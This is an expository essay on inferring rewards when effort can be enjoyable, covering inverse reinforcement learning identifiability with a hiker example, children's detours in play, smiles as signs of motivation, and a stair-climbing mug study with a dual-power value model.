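The ridge path exposes the cost-only learner's mistake only if the hiker enjoys every metre climbed, not just the net height gained. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, a shaping reward must add up to zero over any path that returns to its starting point. A hiker who enjoys only net height therefore gets no net enjoyment from going up a hill and back down. Someone who regularly does this with no other purpose must be getting something from the walk that a potential can't represent.

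A hiker who enjoys every metre will choose the ridge over the direct path 38% of the time, while the cost-only learner predicts 18%. The learner can correct this error by estimating the cost of ascent from the hiker's choices. It will find a net cost of 0.5 for 300 metres, and so 1 for the whole mountain, which gives the right summit value of 2. It can do this without modelling enjoyment of climbing separately. But it has to assume that every metre has the same net cost, which fails for people who like a little effort and dislike a lot. It also has to assume that the ridge doesn't have a better view.

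If the enjoyment of the whole climb were worth 4, the climb's net effort would be −1 and the hiker would prefer the ridge. People who saw this might conclude that the hiker likes climbing, but a system that allows only positive costs can't reach that conclusion. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* requires every action to cost at least 1 and shows that no set of costs can make a plan optimal if some of its actions could be left out. Its algorithm looks for costs that make as many of the observed plans as possible optimal, so it would leave the walk along the ridge unexplained.

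### Watching the hiker somewhere else

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows which reward functions fit a softmax agent's policy in one environment. If the learner knows γ and has fixed the scale of the rewards, they are exactly the functions that differ from the true reward function by a potential.

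The logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities is a reward function that always fits. The hiker climbs on 73% of days and stays at home on 27%, so climbing gets a reward of about −0.31 and staying at home about −1.31. The difference is 1, as it should be, and these rewards reproduce the hiker's behavior exactly, even though they give the summit no value.

This strange reward function is still useful. A potential adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given starting point, so van der Laan and colleagues can calculate how much better one policy is than another without knowing the true rewards. They can also calculate what happens when an agent loses some of its options. A learner could estimate how much the hiker would lose if one of two footpaths closed. It couldn't estimate the gain from a new cable car, because nobody has seen the hiker accept or refuse one.

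Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the agent. They distinguish two reasons why rewards are hard to identify. Some reward functions lead to the same best behavior in every environment, such as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same four states. They call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, like a choice between dollars and cents. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions both fit the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior in other environments. A learner that can arrange any links between states and actions can eliminate experimental unidentifiability with a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

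The model attaches rewards to states, so it can include the effort of climbing only if a state records how the hiker got there, such as "halfway up, on foot". Even then, adding the same number to every state's reward doesn't change the predicted behavior, so the experiments can't show whether a day at home is pleasant, neutral or dull.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use many tasks to reduce the ambiguity and aim to predict what people would want in new ones. They point out that a robot working alongside a person in a single environment still faces the same problem, even though the person can help resolve its uncertainty.

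Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow rewards to depend on actions as well as states, so their result covers effort directly. They prove that two environments are enough to identify a softmax agent's rewards up to a constant if actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes in each. Two different discount factors can also be enough.

Suppose that clouds hide the summit on half of all days, that the hiker can't tell in advance which days, and that a summit in cloud is worth nothing. The climb now has an expected utility of 0.5R − N. With the true values of 2 and 1, this is 0, so the hiker climbs half the time. The cost-only learner's values of 4 and 3 give −1, so it predicts that the hiker climbs 27% of the time. Together with the earlier finding that R − N = 1, the new frequency determines both R and N. Observing a more impatient hiker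 with the same tastes would work equally well if the wait to reach the summit halved its value, because the strain and the enjoyment both come during the climb. The change has to affect the climb and the summit differently, so closing a path that the hiker never uses would not help the learner.

### What resting is worth

A learner with only one environment needs an extra assumption. For each state, the choice probabilities provide one number fewer than there are rewards, because they have to add up to 1. In economics, researchers usually fill this gap with an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize this to an anchor policy. In the version that Rawat and Rust give, some known policy μ has an expected reward of zero in every state:

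Σ μ(a|s) · r(s, a) = 0

The sum runs over the actions a available in state s. For the hiker, the natural choice of μ is to rest. Using the formula then means assuming that resting is worth exactly 0, both at home and on the mountain.

That may be wrong in either place. If boredom gives a day at home a value of −1, a summit value of 1 is enough to explain why the hiker climbs on 73% of days. A learner that sets the value of resting at 0 estimates a summit value of 2, even when it is given the exact net effort, because it counts the relief from boredom as part of the summit's value. On days when a friend is staying and home isn't boring, the hiker will climb half the time, but the learner still predicts 73%.

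The assumption that sitting still is worth 0 causes a larger error at the summit. The hiker may value the summit mainly for the chance to sit down and look at the view. The learner can then explain the climb only by adding the value of the view to the last steps up and making the first steps down costly. This makes the value of the goal look like enjoyment of effort, which is the opposite of the mistake of treating effort only as a cost.

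*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a better way to choose an anchor when other data exist. In medicine, a researcher could use records of how patients fared under standard care to set the average reward of that care in each state. For the hiker, the equivalent would be a separate measure of how good it is to rest in each place.

Another approach, adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the anchor by learning a potential along with the reward, using a separate neural network for each. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs. With the reward from this method, the ant learned to crawl, while an ant trained with an earlier method failed completely. But the method is guaranteed to separate the reward from the potential only if each action's outcome is certain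 and the reward depends only on the state. The strain and pleasure of climbing usually depend on the action, and in that case a change in one network can cancel a change in the other.

With a sound anchor, a general reward for actions can represent net effort as positive or negative. Rawat and Rust report a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied adversarial IRL to people reading fiction in instalments. They set the payoff from quitting at 0 and estimated the payoff from each further instalment from its text. This payoff can be positive or negative, so the model can represent both a dull chapter that someone reads to reach a good ending and a chapter that is a pleasure in itself. The model doesn't measure effort, however, and it estimates only the net payoff, which combines the cost of access with the enjoyment. For the hiker, a similar model would estimate N but not how much of it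 was strain and how much was pleasure.

### Enjoyment or a mistake

All these results assume that the agent chooses sensibly, apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behavior and includes any biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because the planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the observed policy.

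A hiker who always climbs may therefore love the summit and plan well, hate the summit and always pick the worst option, or want nothing and climb out of habit. A learner that can predict everything the hiker will do still can't rule out any of these explanations, and watching the hiker in more environments may not help. If the learner then acts on the hiker's behalf, its policy will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function.

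Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behavior is not enough to identify the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behavior, and the explanation from habit contains little else, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to a program, so the explanation that the hiker hates summits is about as simple as the explanation that the hiker loves them. The argument is partly informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the result is false in a contrived language.

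Most people would still reject the explanation that the hiker hates summits. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often judge each other's irrationality in the same way, but conclude that people must share assumptions that can't be inferred from behavior alone.

A more ordinary mistake is harder to rule out. Suppose a hiker gets no enjoyment from climbing but always underestimates the strain, expecting the whole climb to cost 1 when it costs 3. This hiker makes the same choices as the one who enjoys climbing, whether the options include the direct path, the ridge, the cable car or a summit in cloud. An observer who varies the cable car fare will correctly infer a goal value of 2 for both. But each climb leaves the hiker who enjoys it 1 unit better off and the one who misjudges the strain 1 unit worse off, so a good adviser would encourage the first and warn the second. To tell them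 apart, the adviser would need evidence about how they feel on the way up, or an assumption, such as that people learn from experience how tiring a climb is.

### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

How much a wrong model of behavior matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system needs people's true preferences if it is meant to find out what they want, but not if it only imitates them. They derive exact conditions for how far people's behavior can depart from the standard models, including perfect optimality and softmax choice, before a learner draws false conclusions about the reward. They don't expect anyone to eliminate ambiguity or misspecification completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

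Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and eight types of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A learner that treated systematically biased people as rational with random noise could do worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its prior. A learner that assumed the right type of bias, but only roughly the right strength, did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

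None of the eight makes the work itself rewarding, but omitting enjoyment can have the same effect. Suppose the cost-only learner starts with equal probabilities for summit values of 2 and 4, and the hiker then climbs on seven days out of ten. The probability the learner assigns to 4, the wrong value, rises from 50% to about 98%.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of a person's behavior can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For any data set from a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose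 rewards the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. They do this by altering the person's behavior at precisely the actions in the data, and they consider such a case unlikely in practice.

Under a further condition, they prove a limit on the error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, while π* is the person's true policy and π̃ is the model's. The left side averages over possible data sets, and the right side averages over the states the person visits. The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further.

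For the hiker, the limit is too loose to help. The only parameter is R, with a true value of 2 and an estimate of 4, so the squared error is 4. The KL divergence is about 0.46. If the learner considers summit values from 0 to 4, c is about 0.045 and the formula allows a squared error of about 20, but no squared error in that range can exceed 16. The limit is more useful when the model is nearly right. If the enjoyment were worth only 0.2, the formula would allow an error of about 0.43, compared with a true error of 0.2.

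Hong and colleagues also found, in simulations and with human players of the game Lunar Lander, that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. This is encouraging for anyone refining a good model. But they assume that the true reward is identifiable, and note that a new environment can magnify a small error in the reward.

A more cautious approach is to allow for imperfect behavior from the start. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with those limits. If the hiker's limit were 1 unit, the cost-only learner would allow any summit value of 2 or more, a wide range that includes the true value. If the limit were 0.5, it would allow only values of 2.5 or more, which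 would exclude the true value.

A learner that is mistaken about the available options can infer enjoyment where there is none. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a different hiker finds the climb a pure strain of 3 and values the summit at 4. If the learner wrongly believes that a cable car was running for a fare of 0.5, it will conclude that the climb's net effort is below 0.5 and that this hiker must enjoy it.

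### Calibrating on something neutral

A learner could also find out how someone responds to effort when little else is at stake. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose this as a test of moral motivation. A volunteer who keeps helping as the shifts get longer seems to care about the cause, but may be insensitive to cost in general. The researchers therefore look for a person or machine that is less sensitive to cost when helping others but still responds to it in morally neutral tasks.

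They tried the idea on reinforcement learning agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could reach and eat all the fruit. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit and often needed the tall one to pick it. They put a desert between the two kinds of fruit and varied its width. The wider the desert, the more time the tall agent needed to help. Distance affected the tall agent's helping less when its training had included a reward for the short agent's welfare. The results differed only in how agents responded to the cost of helping, and they didn't show that the neutral comparison could catch an agent that was insensitive to all costs.

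Mao and colleagues took the idea partly from animal experiments in which the number of responses needed for a reward rises from 2 to 4 to 8 until the animal gives up. Researchers treat the point where it gives up, called the break point, as the most effort the animal will make for the reward. If the animal likes the task itself, the break point makes the reward seem more valuable than it is, and a neutral comparison could correct for that.

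For the hiker, the neutral task might be to collect a parcel worth 1.5 from a hut that takes the same climb to reach. The cost-only learner predicts that the hiker will go 18% of the time, but the hiker actually goes 62% of the time. From this gap, the learner can infer that the climb's net effort is 1 and correct its estimate of the summit's value from 4 to 2. It has to use how often the hiker goes, not only how quickly the hiker gives up as the climb gets harder, because enjoyment that came as a fixed bonus for getting out of the house would raise the number of trips without making the hiker less sensitive to extra strain.

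The correction works only if the hiker enjoys both climbs equally. A hiker who enjoys climbing only on the way to a summit would collect the parcel 18% of the time, as the cost-only learner predicts. This match would seem to confirm that the climb is pure strain, and the learner would keep estimating the summit's value at 4.

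## Children who take the long way round in play

Like the hypothetical hiker who enjoys climbing only on the way to a summit, children are more willing to make an effort on some occasions than on others. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found that four- and five-year-olds walk straight to a box of stickers when an adult needs it, but often follow a winding spiral to the same box when they are playing. An observer who treats effort only as a cost can't explain the spiral by supposing that the children love stickers, because the direct route would have got them the same stickers sooner.

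### Helping and playing

Chu and Schulz first asked whether children associate wasted effort with play. They told 24 children, aged three to six, three stories, each about two characters with the same task. In the first, one character picked up sticks from the ground for a campfire, while the other jumped for sticks on a tree. In the second, one ran straight to a box to get a key, while the other hopped towards it in a spiral. In the third, one pressed one button in a lift, while the other pressed all fifteen. The experimenter said that one of each pair was playing and asked which. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character every time, and nine chose it in two stories out of three. But the children had to pick one of the two, and the inefficient characters were more eye-catching, so Chu and Schulz treat this result as only suggestive.

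They then tested how children themselves act. Each of 38 four- and five-year-olds did one task to help an adult and another as play. One room had pencils in a cup and more on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of dots and tape on the carpet. When the experimenter said she needed a pencil or the stickers, 82% of the children took the easy option. When she said she had paperwork to do and suggested getting them as a game, 66% did something harder.

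The stickers gave the clearer result. None of the 19 children who fetched them to help took a detour, but 12 of the 19 who fetched them in play took one or made the trip harder in some other way. With the pencils, 7 of 19 children reached for one on the wall even when they were helping, and the difference between helping and playing was not significant. A pencil on a wall may be more interesting than one in a cup, so these children may have wanted that particular pencil. This explanation doesn't apply to the stickers, because the box was the same whichever way a child walked to it.

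Children who chose a harder way followed it carefully. In play, all 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who didn't go straight to the stickers, 11 stayed within a footstep of the spiral, and the other strayed for only a few steps. Six children went round twice before they took any stickers, one went round five times, and one walked the spiral backwards.

Children may work faster simply because someone else is waiting, so the practical task in the search experiments also benefited the child, who needed a ball to roll down a ramp toy or a musical button to make a puppet dance. The ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or in one of a set of twelve. A child who starts with the single drawer will open about 4 drawers on average, and one who starts with the twelve will open about 10. The button might be on a toy with two buttons or on one with eight.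 After the practical task, the experimenter proposed a game of hide-and-seek with the other set of materials and let the child choose where to play.

| Task | Children | Chose the harder option for a practical purpose | Chose it in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils and stickers | 38, aged 4–5 | 18% | 66% |
| Search, first experiment | 40, aged 4–5 | 23% | 60% |
| Search, replication | 40, aged 4–5 | 25% | 75% |
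| Search, replication | 29, aged 3 | 59% | 76% |

The difference between practical tasks and play was significant in all three groups of older children but not among the three-year-olds. In the first search experiment, 60% chose the larger space in play, which was not significantly more than half. Most of the older children who made this choice, 63% in the first experiment and 70% in the replication, knew that the smaller space would be easier if they really wanted to find the target. Three-year-olds did no better than chance when asked which space would be easier, so they may not have realized which search was harder.

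The children also searched the eight-button toy methodically. Of the 22 who needed more than one press, 18 tried the buttons in order around the circle, including all eight three-year-olds.

One weakness is that the experimenter always mentioned playing or a game in the play trials. Some children may have made the task harder because they thought a game requires it. Chu and Schulz doubt that the wording explains the results, since games usually have fixed rules and these children made up their own.

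### Why no value of the stickers explains the spiral

Suppose the direct walk takes 5 steps, the spiral takes 40, and each step costs 1 unit. The stickers are worth R either way, so

U(direct) = R − 5 and U(spiral) = R − 40

The direct walk is better by 35 units whether R is 1 or 1,000. When an agent jumps the only barrier in its way, an observer can always explain the jump by raising the value of what lies behind it. Here R cancels, as it also does in the softmax model:

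P(spiral) = exp(β(R − 40)) / [exp(β(R − 5)) + exp(β(R − 40))] = 1 / (1 + exp(35β))

At β = 1, this probability is less than one in a quadrillion. It rises to about 3% at β = 0.1 and 41% at β = 0.01, but stays below half for any β above 0. Yet 12 of 19 children (63%) chose a harder way to the stickers. A cost-only observer can come closest to this rate by setting β near 0 and concluding that the children choose almost at random.

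This mistake affects predictions about everything else the child does. Suppose a child values a sticker 3 units more than a pencil and has a true β of 1, and so takes the sticker 95% of the time. An observer who has lowered β to 0.01 because of the spiral predicts 51%. The cost-only observer of the hiker overestimated the value of the summit, whereas the observer of the spiral learns nothing about the value of the stickers and greatly underestimates how reliably the child acts on preferences.

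*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a system that could make this mistake. The system estimates each agent's preferences and β, and a higher β corresponds to more direct movement towards the goal. It would therefore give a child on the spiral a low β.

But the way the children walked is hard to reconcile with random choice. A child who was equally likely to stay on the line or leave it at each of the 40 steps would complete the spiral about once in a trillion attempts. The observer needs a β near 0 to explain the choice of route and a high β to explain the steps along it. Chu and Schulz call the children's behavior "conditionally rational", meaning that a child at play adopts different costs and rewards, then acts efficiently given those.

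An observer who allows effort to have a positive value can fit both. With β = 1, a 63% chance of taking the spiral means that the extra 35 steps are worth about 0.5 units more than they cost. In the cost-only model, the same steps are a loss of 35. This correction still doesn't determine R, because R cancels out. To estimate R, the observer would have to see whether the child chooses the stickers over something else, or whether the child still walks to an empty box.

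The behavior of the child who went round five times came close to the empty-box test. At one point the child picked up the stickers, put them back and set off again. Getting the stickers can't have been the reason for the next lap, because the child had already had them in hand.

R cancels only if the stickers are worth the same by either route. If each step adds a fraction w to their value, the spiral is the better choice when w·R is greater than 1. A child who expects this bonus should take the spiral more often for a full box than for a box with one sticker, while a child who just enjoys the walk should take it equally often for both.

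### When the movement is the goal

Perhaps walking the spiral is part of what the child wants to achieve. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, found that adults do attribute such goals to others, but only when they can't explain the movements in another way. They showed 128 adults an animated character that jumped and slid from side to side. For 26 of them, the scene included colored balls and boxes, and the character appeared to be sorting the balls. All 26 said that this was its intention. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said that the character simply intended to make those movements, and 33 supposed that it had an external goal, such as reaching something above it.

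When Schachner and Carey then showed how Tim continued, 84% of those who saw the movements as his goal had expectations that fitted the same pattern continuing. The movements also had to look intentional. When a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path, none of 30 adults said that moving was his goal.

In the last experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. None of the 30 adults who saw only this said that jumping was his goal. When he jumped towards the box and then away again, 10 of 30 did. The proportion stayed between 33% and 43% when he made more jumps back and forth, so people seem to have responded to the inefficiency of the path rather than the amount of movement.

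Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Any movement could be someone's goal, so an observer has to divide the small prior probability of such goals among a huge number of possible movements. If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a child wants to walk some particular path, and considers 1,000 paths equally likely, each path has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. If the child walks straight to the box, it is about 100,000 times more probable that the child wants the stickers than that the child wants to walk in a straight line. If the child walks the spiral, the main alternative is that the child is moving at random, which would produce this path once in a trillion attempts. It is then about 10 million times more probable that the child wants to walk the spiral than that the child is moving at random.

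Observers who reason this way notice only those cases where liking to move makes someone inefficient. This fits the account by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in which observers treat actions as costs by default.

An action can also be inefficient and still achieve something external, as the spiral does. Schachner and Carey expect people to see two sub-goals in such cases, one to perform the movements and one to reach the external end. The child's utility is then

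U = R + M − C

where M is the value of completing the path. For the spiral to be better than the direct walk, M has to be more than 35.

### Four explanations for the missing value

The children's choice of route shows only that something about the spiral makes up for 35 units of extra cost. They may enjoy the exertion, want to complete that path, like setting the rules, or be curious.

If children enjoy effort, that would explain why some of them walked extra laps. It doesn't explain why nobody took a detour when helping, unless the thought of an adult waiting outweighed the fun. But about three-quarters of the older children chose the easier search even when the practical task was for their own benefit. A child who enjoys exertion also has no reason to follow the line, since 40 steps anywhere else would be just as enjoyable.

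Chu and Schulz point out that children don't like all hard tasks. Few would double their walk to the school bus for fun, or want their missing shoes to be harder to find. The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026) describes a study in which five- to seven-year-olds were more willing to try something hard if they thought they had done well on earlier hard tasks. Doing well on easy tasks did little to encourage them. If they valued effort whatever the outcome, their earlier success should have mattered less.

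A goal that includes following the path explains why the children kept so closely to the line. But an observer can propose such a goal for any route after seeing it, so the explanation needs to predict something new. For example, if someone moved the stickers to a point halfway round the spiral, a child who wanted to complete the path would pick them up and carry on to the centre.

If children enjoy choosing their own constraints, that would explain why those who take the spiral in play don't want a longer walk to the bus, which somebody else has imposed. Chu and Schulz note that children asked what makes an activity playful often mention choice and autonomy. They suspect that children also enjoy changing the rewards. They predict that a child would run faster to earn made-up points than to fetch a part that a toy needs, and would rather tidy pencils into a box with a hole in the bottom than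 into an ordinary one. They have not tested these predictions, and their experiments gave children only limited freedom. Adults had laid out the spiral, and the hide-and-seek game offered just two places to play.

Curiosity fits the search games best. If the experimenter hides the ball in whichever set the child picks, a child who picks the single drawer already knows where the ball is. The spiral offers less to find out, because its whole course is visible on the carpet, though children might still learn about their own abilities from it. In *Fun isn't easy*, Goddu, Rule and colleagues call this motive competence-based curiosity and argue that it should lead children to make a game harder when they play for fun than when they play to win. They asked 37 children aged 4 to 10 how to set up a new bowling game, and the children did favor harder setups when playing for fun. Curiosity about ability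 could also explain why success on hard tasks encourages children more than success on easy ones, but it is a weaker explanation for a fifth lap of the same spiral.

Researchers could test these explanations by changing the sticker task in three ways while keeping the direct route open. Each explanation makes a different prediction about which changes would leave the long route appealing to the child.

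| What makes up for the extra cost | An adult chooses the spiral for the child | The long route is a plain corridor | The child has already walked the spiral many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying effort | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanting to complete the spiral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choosing one's own constraints | Less | Yes, if the child picks it | Yes |
| Curiosity | Yes | Less | No |

Real results would be less tidy, because children get tired and bored and may have several of these motives at once. Practical tasks alone would not be enough to calibrate the model, because children avoid extra steps when they are helping.

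### Judging enjoyment from pay and smiles

To judge whether someone enjoys an activity, people can also consider what else the person gets from it. *Smiling Signals Intrinsic Motivation* (Cheng, Mukhopadhyay and Williams, 2016) describes a 1974 experiment by Deci and colleagues in which participants judged the intrinsic motivation of college students who had spent three hours coloring pictures for a reward. Participants thought the students had done the coloring less for its own sake when the reward was high and depended on performance. This is reasonable, because a high reward is enough to explain the work, but it means observers will tend to miss the enjoyment of people who are well paid for work they enjoy.

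Cheng and colleagues tested whether people use smiles as evidence of why a couple married. They showed 164 students a photograph of a newly married couple with either small or big smiles, and asked why they had married. When the students believed the photograph was taken the day after the wedding, big smiles raised their average rating of intrinsic motives, such as love, from 5.06 to 5.59 on a 7-point scale. The size of the smiles made no significant difference when the students believed it was taken the day before. They seem to have counted a smile as evidence only if the wedding could have caused it.

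In a second study, 131 students saw a website on which smiling customers recommended an estate agent. Bigger smiles made the customers seem more sincere only if the students had first read that companies sometimes get endorsements from unwilling customers. In that group, ratings of intrinsic motivation rose from 3.75 to 4.35.

An observer who learns that someone enjoys an activity should need less of any other reward to explain why they do it. Cheng and colleagues' participants adjusted only slightly. In the wedding study, bigger smiles lowered ratings of extrinsic motives, such as money and fame, only from 3.33 to 3.02, and in the second study they had no significant effect on them. Ratings of intrinsic and extrinsic motives in the wedding study correlated at only −0.19. If people judge effort in the same way, they could recognize that a hiker enjoys climbing and still overestimate how much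 the hiker values the summit. It is uncertain whether they do, because the studies concerned marrying someone and recommending an estate agent, which are not obviously hard work. The negative correlation may also be weaker because some people tend to give high ratings on both scales.

In *Distinguishing Motive Through Perception of Emotions* (Jones, Chomiak and colleagues, 2006), observers watched people build towers under more or less motivating conditions, ranked the builders' effort and ticked the emotions they displayed. The rankings matched the conditions well, and the observed emotions accounted for most of the variation in judgments of motivation. But a builder may look happy because building is fun or because the tower is nearly finished, so judging correctly that someone is motivated doesn't show whether the motivation comes from the work or the result.

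Cheng and colleagues found that people smiled more broadly when they wanted to signal intrinsic motivation, so a smile is weaker evidence of it when someone has a reason to seem keen.

Even a sincere smile may not show enjoyment of effort if it comes after the effort ends. In *The pleasure of effort*, earlier rewards increased activity in the smiling muscle after people had finished exerting themselves. A smile halfway round the spiral would be better evidence that a child enjoys the walk, though a child looking forward to the stickers might smile there too.

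## A mug earned by climbing stairs

A child's choice to take the spiral doesn't show how much the extra steps are worth to the child. Marcowski and colleagues measured the value of effort in money by asking 91 adults in Warsaw to choose repeatedly between cash and a mug that came with a number of stairs to climb. They fitted a model in which effort can add value as well as subtract it. The model predicts people's choices better than competing models do, but no number of choices could determine all of its parameters.

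### Stairs ahead and stairs already climbed

The mug was made for the study, and the instructions gave its value as 15 zloty, or about $3.90. In five blocks, participants chose between taking cash and climbing 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs for the mug. The cash offer started at 7.5 zloty in each block. It rose when the person chose the mug and fell when they chose the cash, so it moved towards the amount they found as good as climbing the stairs for the mug.

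Some participants considered future effort: they could have the mug if they climbed the stairs. The others, who considered past effort, read in their instructions that they owned the mug because they had climbed the stairs, and they chose whether to keep it or sell it.

Everyone took part twice, two to three weeks apart. In the first session they imagined the stairs, the mug and the money. In the second, some imagined everything again, while others did a "real" version in which they climbed 270 steps on a stepping machine before they knew what the climb was for. They then saw the mug and learned that they would receive the outcome of one of their choices, picked at random.

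The slopes below describe how the number of stairs affected people's choices. A positive slope means more stairs made people more likely to choose the mug.

| Version | Future effort | Past effort |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Real | −0.19 or −0.20 | +0.10 |

The paper reports both figures for real future effort. The slope for real past effort is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. The evidence that future and past effort differ in the real version is stronger, with an interval for the difference from −0.44 to −0.15. Marcowski and colleagues did not preregister the study.

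Even in the real version, only the description of past effort varied. Everyone had climbed the same 270 steps, but each person was told in one block that she had earned the mug with 45 stairs and in another that she had earned it with 270. The actual work was the same in every block, so a desire to justify it can't easily explain the slope of +0.10, though that is one common explanation of why people value things more when they have worked for them. People may instead have taken a high stair count as a sign of a better mug, or felt that someone who had climbed so far ought to keep it. To measure the effect of the work itself, researchers would have to randomly assign people to climb different amounts.

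The real version also added both a real climb and a real mug, so either could have changed the slopes. Marcowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and that people's choices were not tied to the effort they had made.

Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, had 40 people press a button rapidly with a little finger, at five levels of effort, for a chance to win one of five sums of money. The researchers combined every level with every sum and recorded a brain signal that responds to rewards. When the prize was large and for the participants themselves, the signal tended to be stronger after more effort, but the trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). When the prize was small, effort made no difference to the signal. In a later task, the same people were less willing to choose an option the more effort it took. This resembles the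 contrast between stairs already climbed and stairs still to climb, although the study recorded a brain signal rather than a price, and the trend is weak evidence by itself.

### A benefit and a cost in one equation

Marcowski and colleagues call their equation the dual-power model:

sv(x) = x · [1 + w·d₁·E^g₁ − (1 − w)·d₂·E^g₂]

Here sv(x) is the subjective value of the mug together with the climb to earn it, and x is the mug's nominal value of 15 zloty. E now stands for effort, as a fraction of the 270 stairs, rather than enjoyment. Because of the 1 in the brackets, sv(x) equals x when there is no effort.

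Effort adds w·d₁·E^g₁ to sv(x) and subtracts (1 − w)·d₂·E^g₂ from it. In each term, d sets the size of the effect and g sets its shape. With g = 1, every stair has the same effect. With g above 1, later stairs matter more than earlier ones, and with g below 1 they matter less. The weight w, between 0 and 1, divides a person's attention between the benefits and the costs. A softmax rule then turns the difference between sv(x) and the cash offer into a probability of choosing the mug.

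To illustrate a value that rises and then falls, Marcowski and colleagues set d₁ = 4, g₁ = 1.5, d₂ = 3, g₂ = 3 and w = 0.5. The equation becomes

sv(x) = x · (1 + 2E^1.5 − 1.5E³)

For a 15-zloty mug, this gives the following values.

| Stairs | Added by effort (zloty) | Taken away by effort (zloty) | Mug with its stairs (zloty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 45 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| 75 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
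| 115 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 21.6 |
| 175 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 24.5 |
| 270 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The benefit of effort builds up earlier in the climb than its cost. The mug's value peaks at about 1.67x, or 25 zloty, near E = 0.76 (about 206 stairs), and falls to 1.5x by 270 stairs. The net effort function N is negative throughout, with its lowest point at 206 stairs.

An observer who treats effort only as a cost would greatly overestimate how much someone with this curve values the mug. At 270 stairs, the person is indifferent between the mug and 22.5 zloty in cash. If the observer knows that the strain costs 22.5 zloty but doesn't know about the benefit of effort, they will infer that the mug itself is worth 45 zloty, three times its true value.

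Marcowski and colleagues fitted the model to each participant and sorted the resulting curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Future effort | Past effort |
|---|---|---|
| Value falls with effort | 41% | 25% |
| Value rises with effort | 8% | 16% |
| Value changes direction | 51% | 59% |

The last row contains the remaining curves, which either rise and then fall or fall and then rise. A cost-only model requires value to fall steadily with effort, but for future effort it did so for fewer than half of the participants. The share of mixed curves is probably too high, though, because any change of direction counted and the equation easily produces one. When g₁ and g₂ differ, every curve turns exactly once, and it counts as steadily rising or falling only if the turn lies outside the tested range.

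A single unusual block can also make a curve turn. In Marcowski and colleagues' example of a value that falls and then rises, g₁ is 10, so the benefit at 175 stairs is only about 1% of the benefit at 270. Someone in a generous mood during the 270-stair block could therefore appear to have a mixed curve. They present the four shapes as examples of how people vary, not as separate types of people.

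### How well the model predicts

Marcowski and colleagues tested the dual-power model by fitting it to 70% of each person's choices and predicting the other 30%, repeating this 100 times with different splits. It predicted 72.8% of choices correctly for future effort and 71.1% for past effort. The second-best models were a single power function for future effort (67.4%) and, for past effort, a rule of thumb from research on choices between earlier and later payments (67.1%). The dual-power model also had the lowest average prediction error, but it was the best model in only about a third of individual cases.

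None of the rivals allowed effort to have benefits and costs at the same time, so the result supports a model with both over models with only one, but it doesn't show that this equation is right. The 30% of choices also came from the same five stair counts as the other 70%, so the test provides little evidence about the curve between 175 and 270 stairs, where the example peaks.

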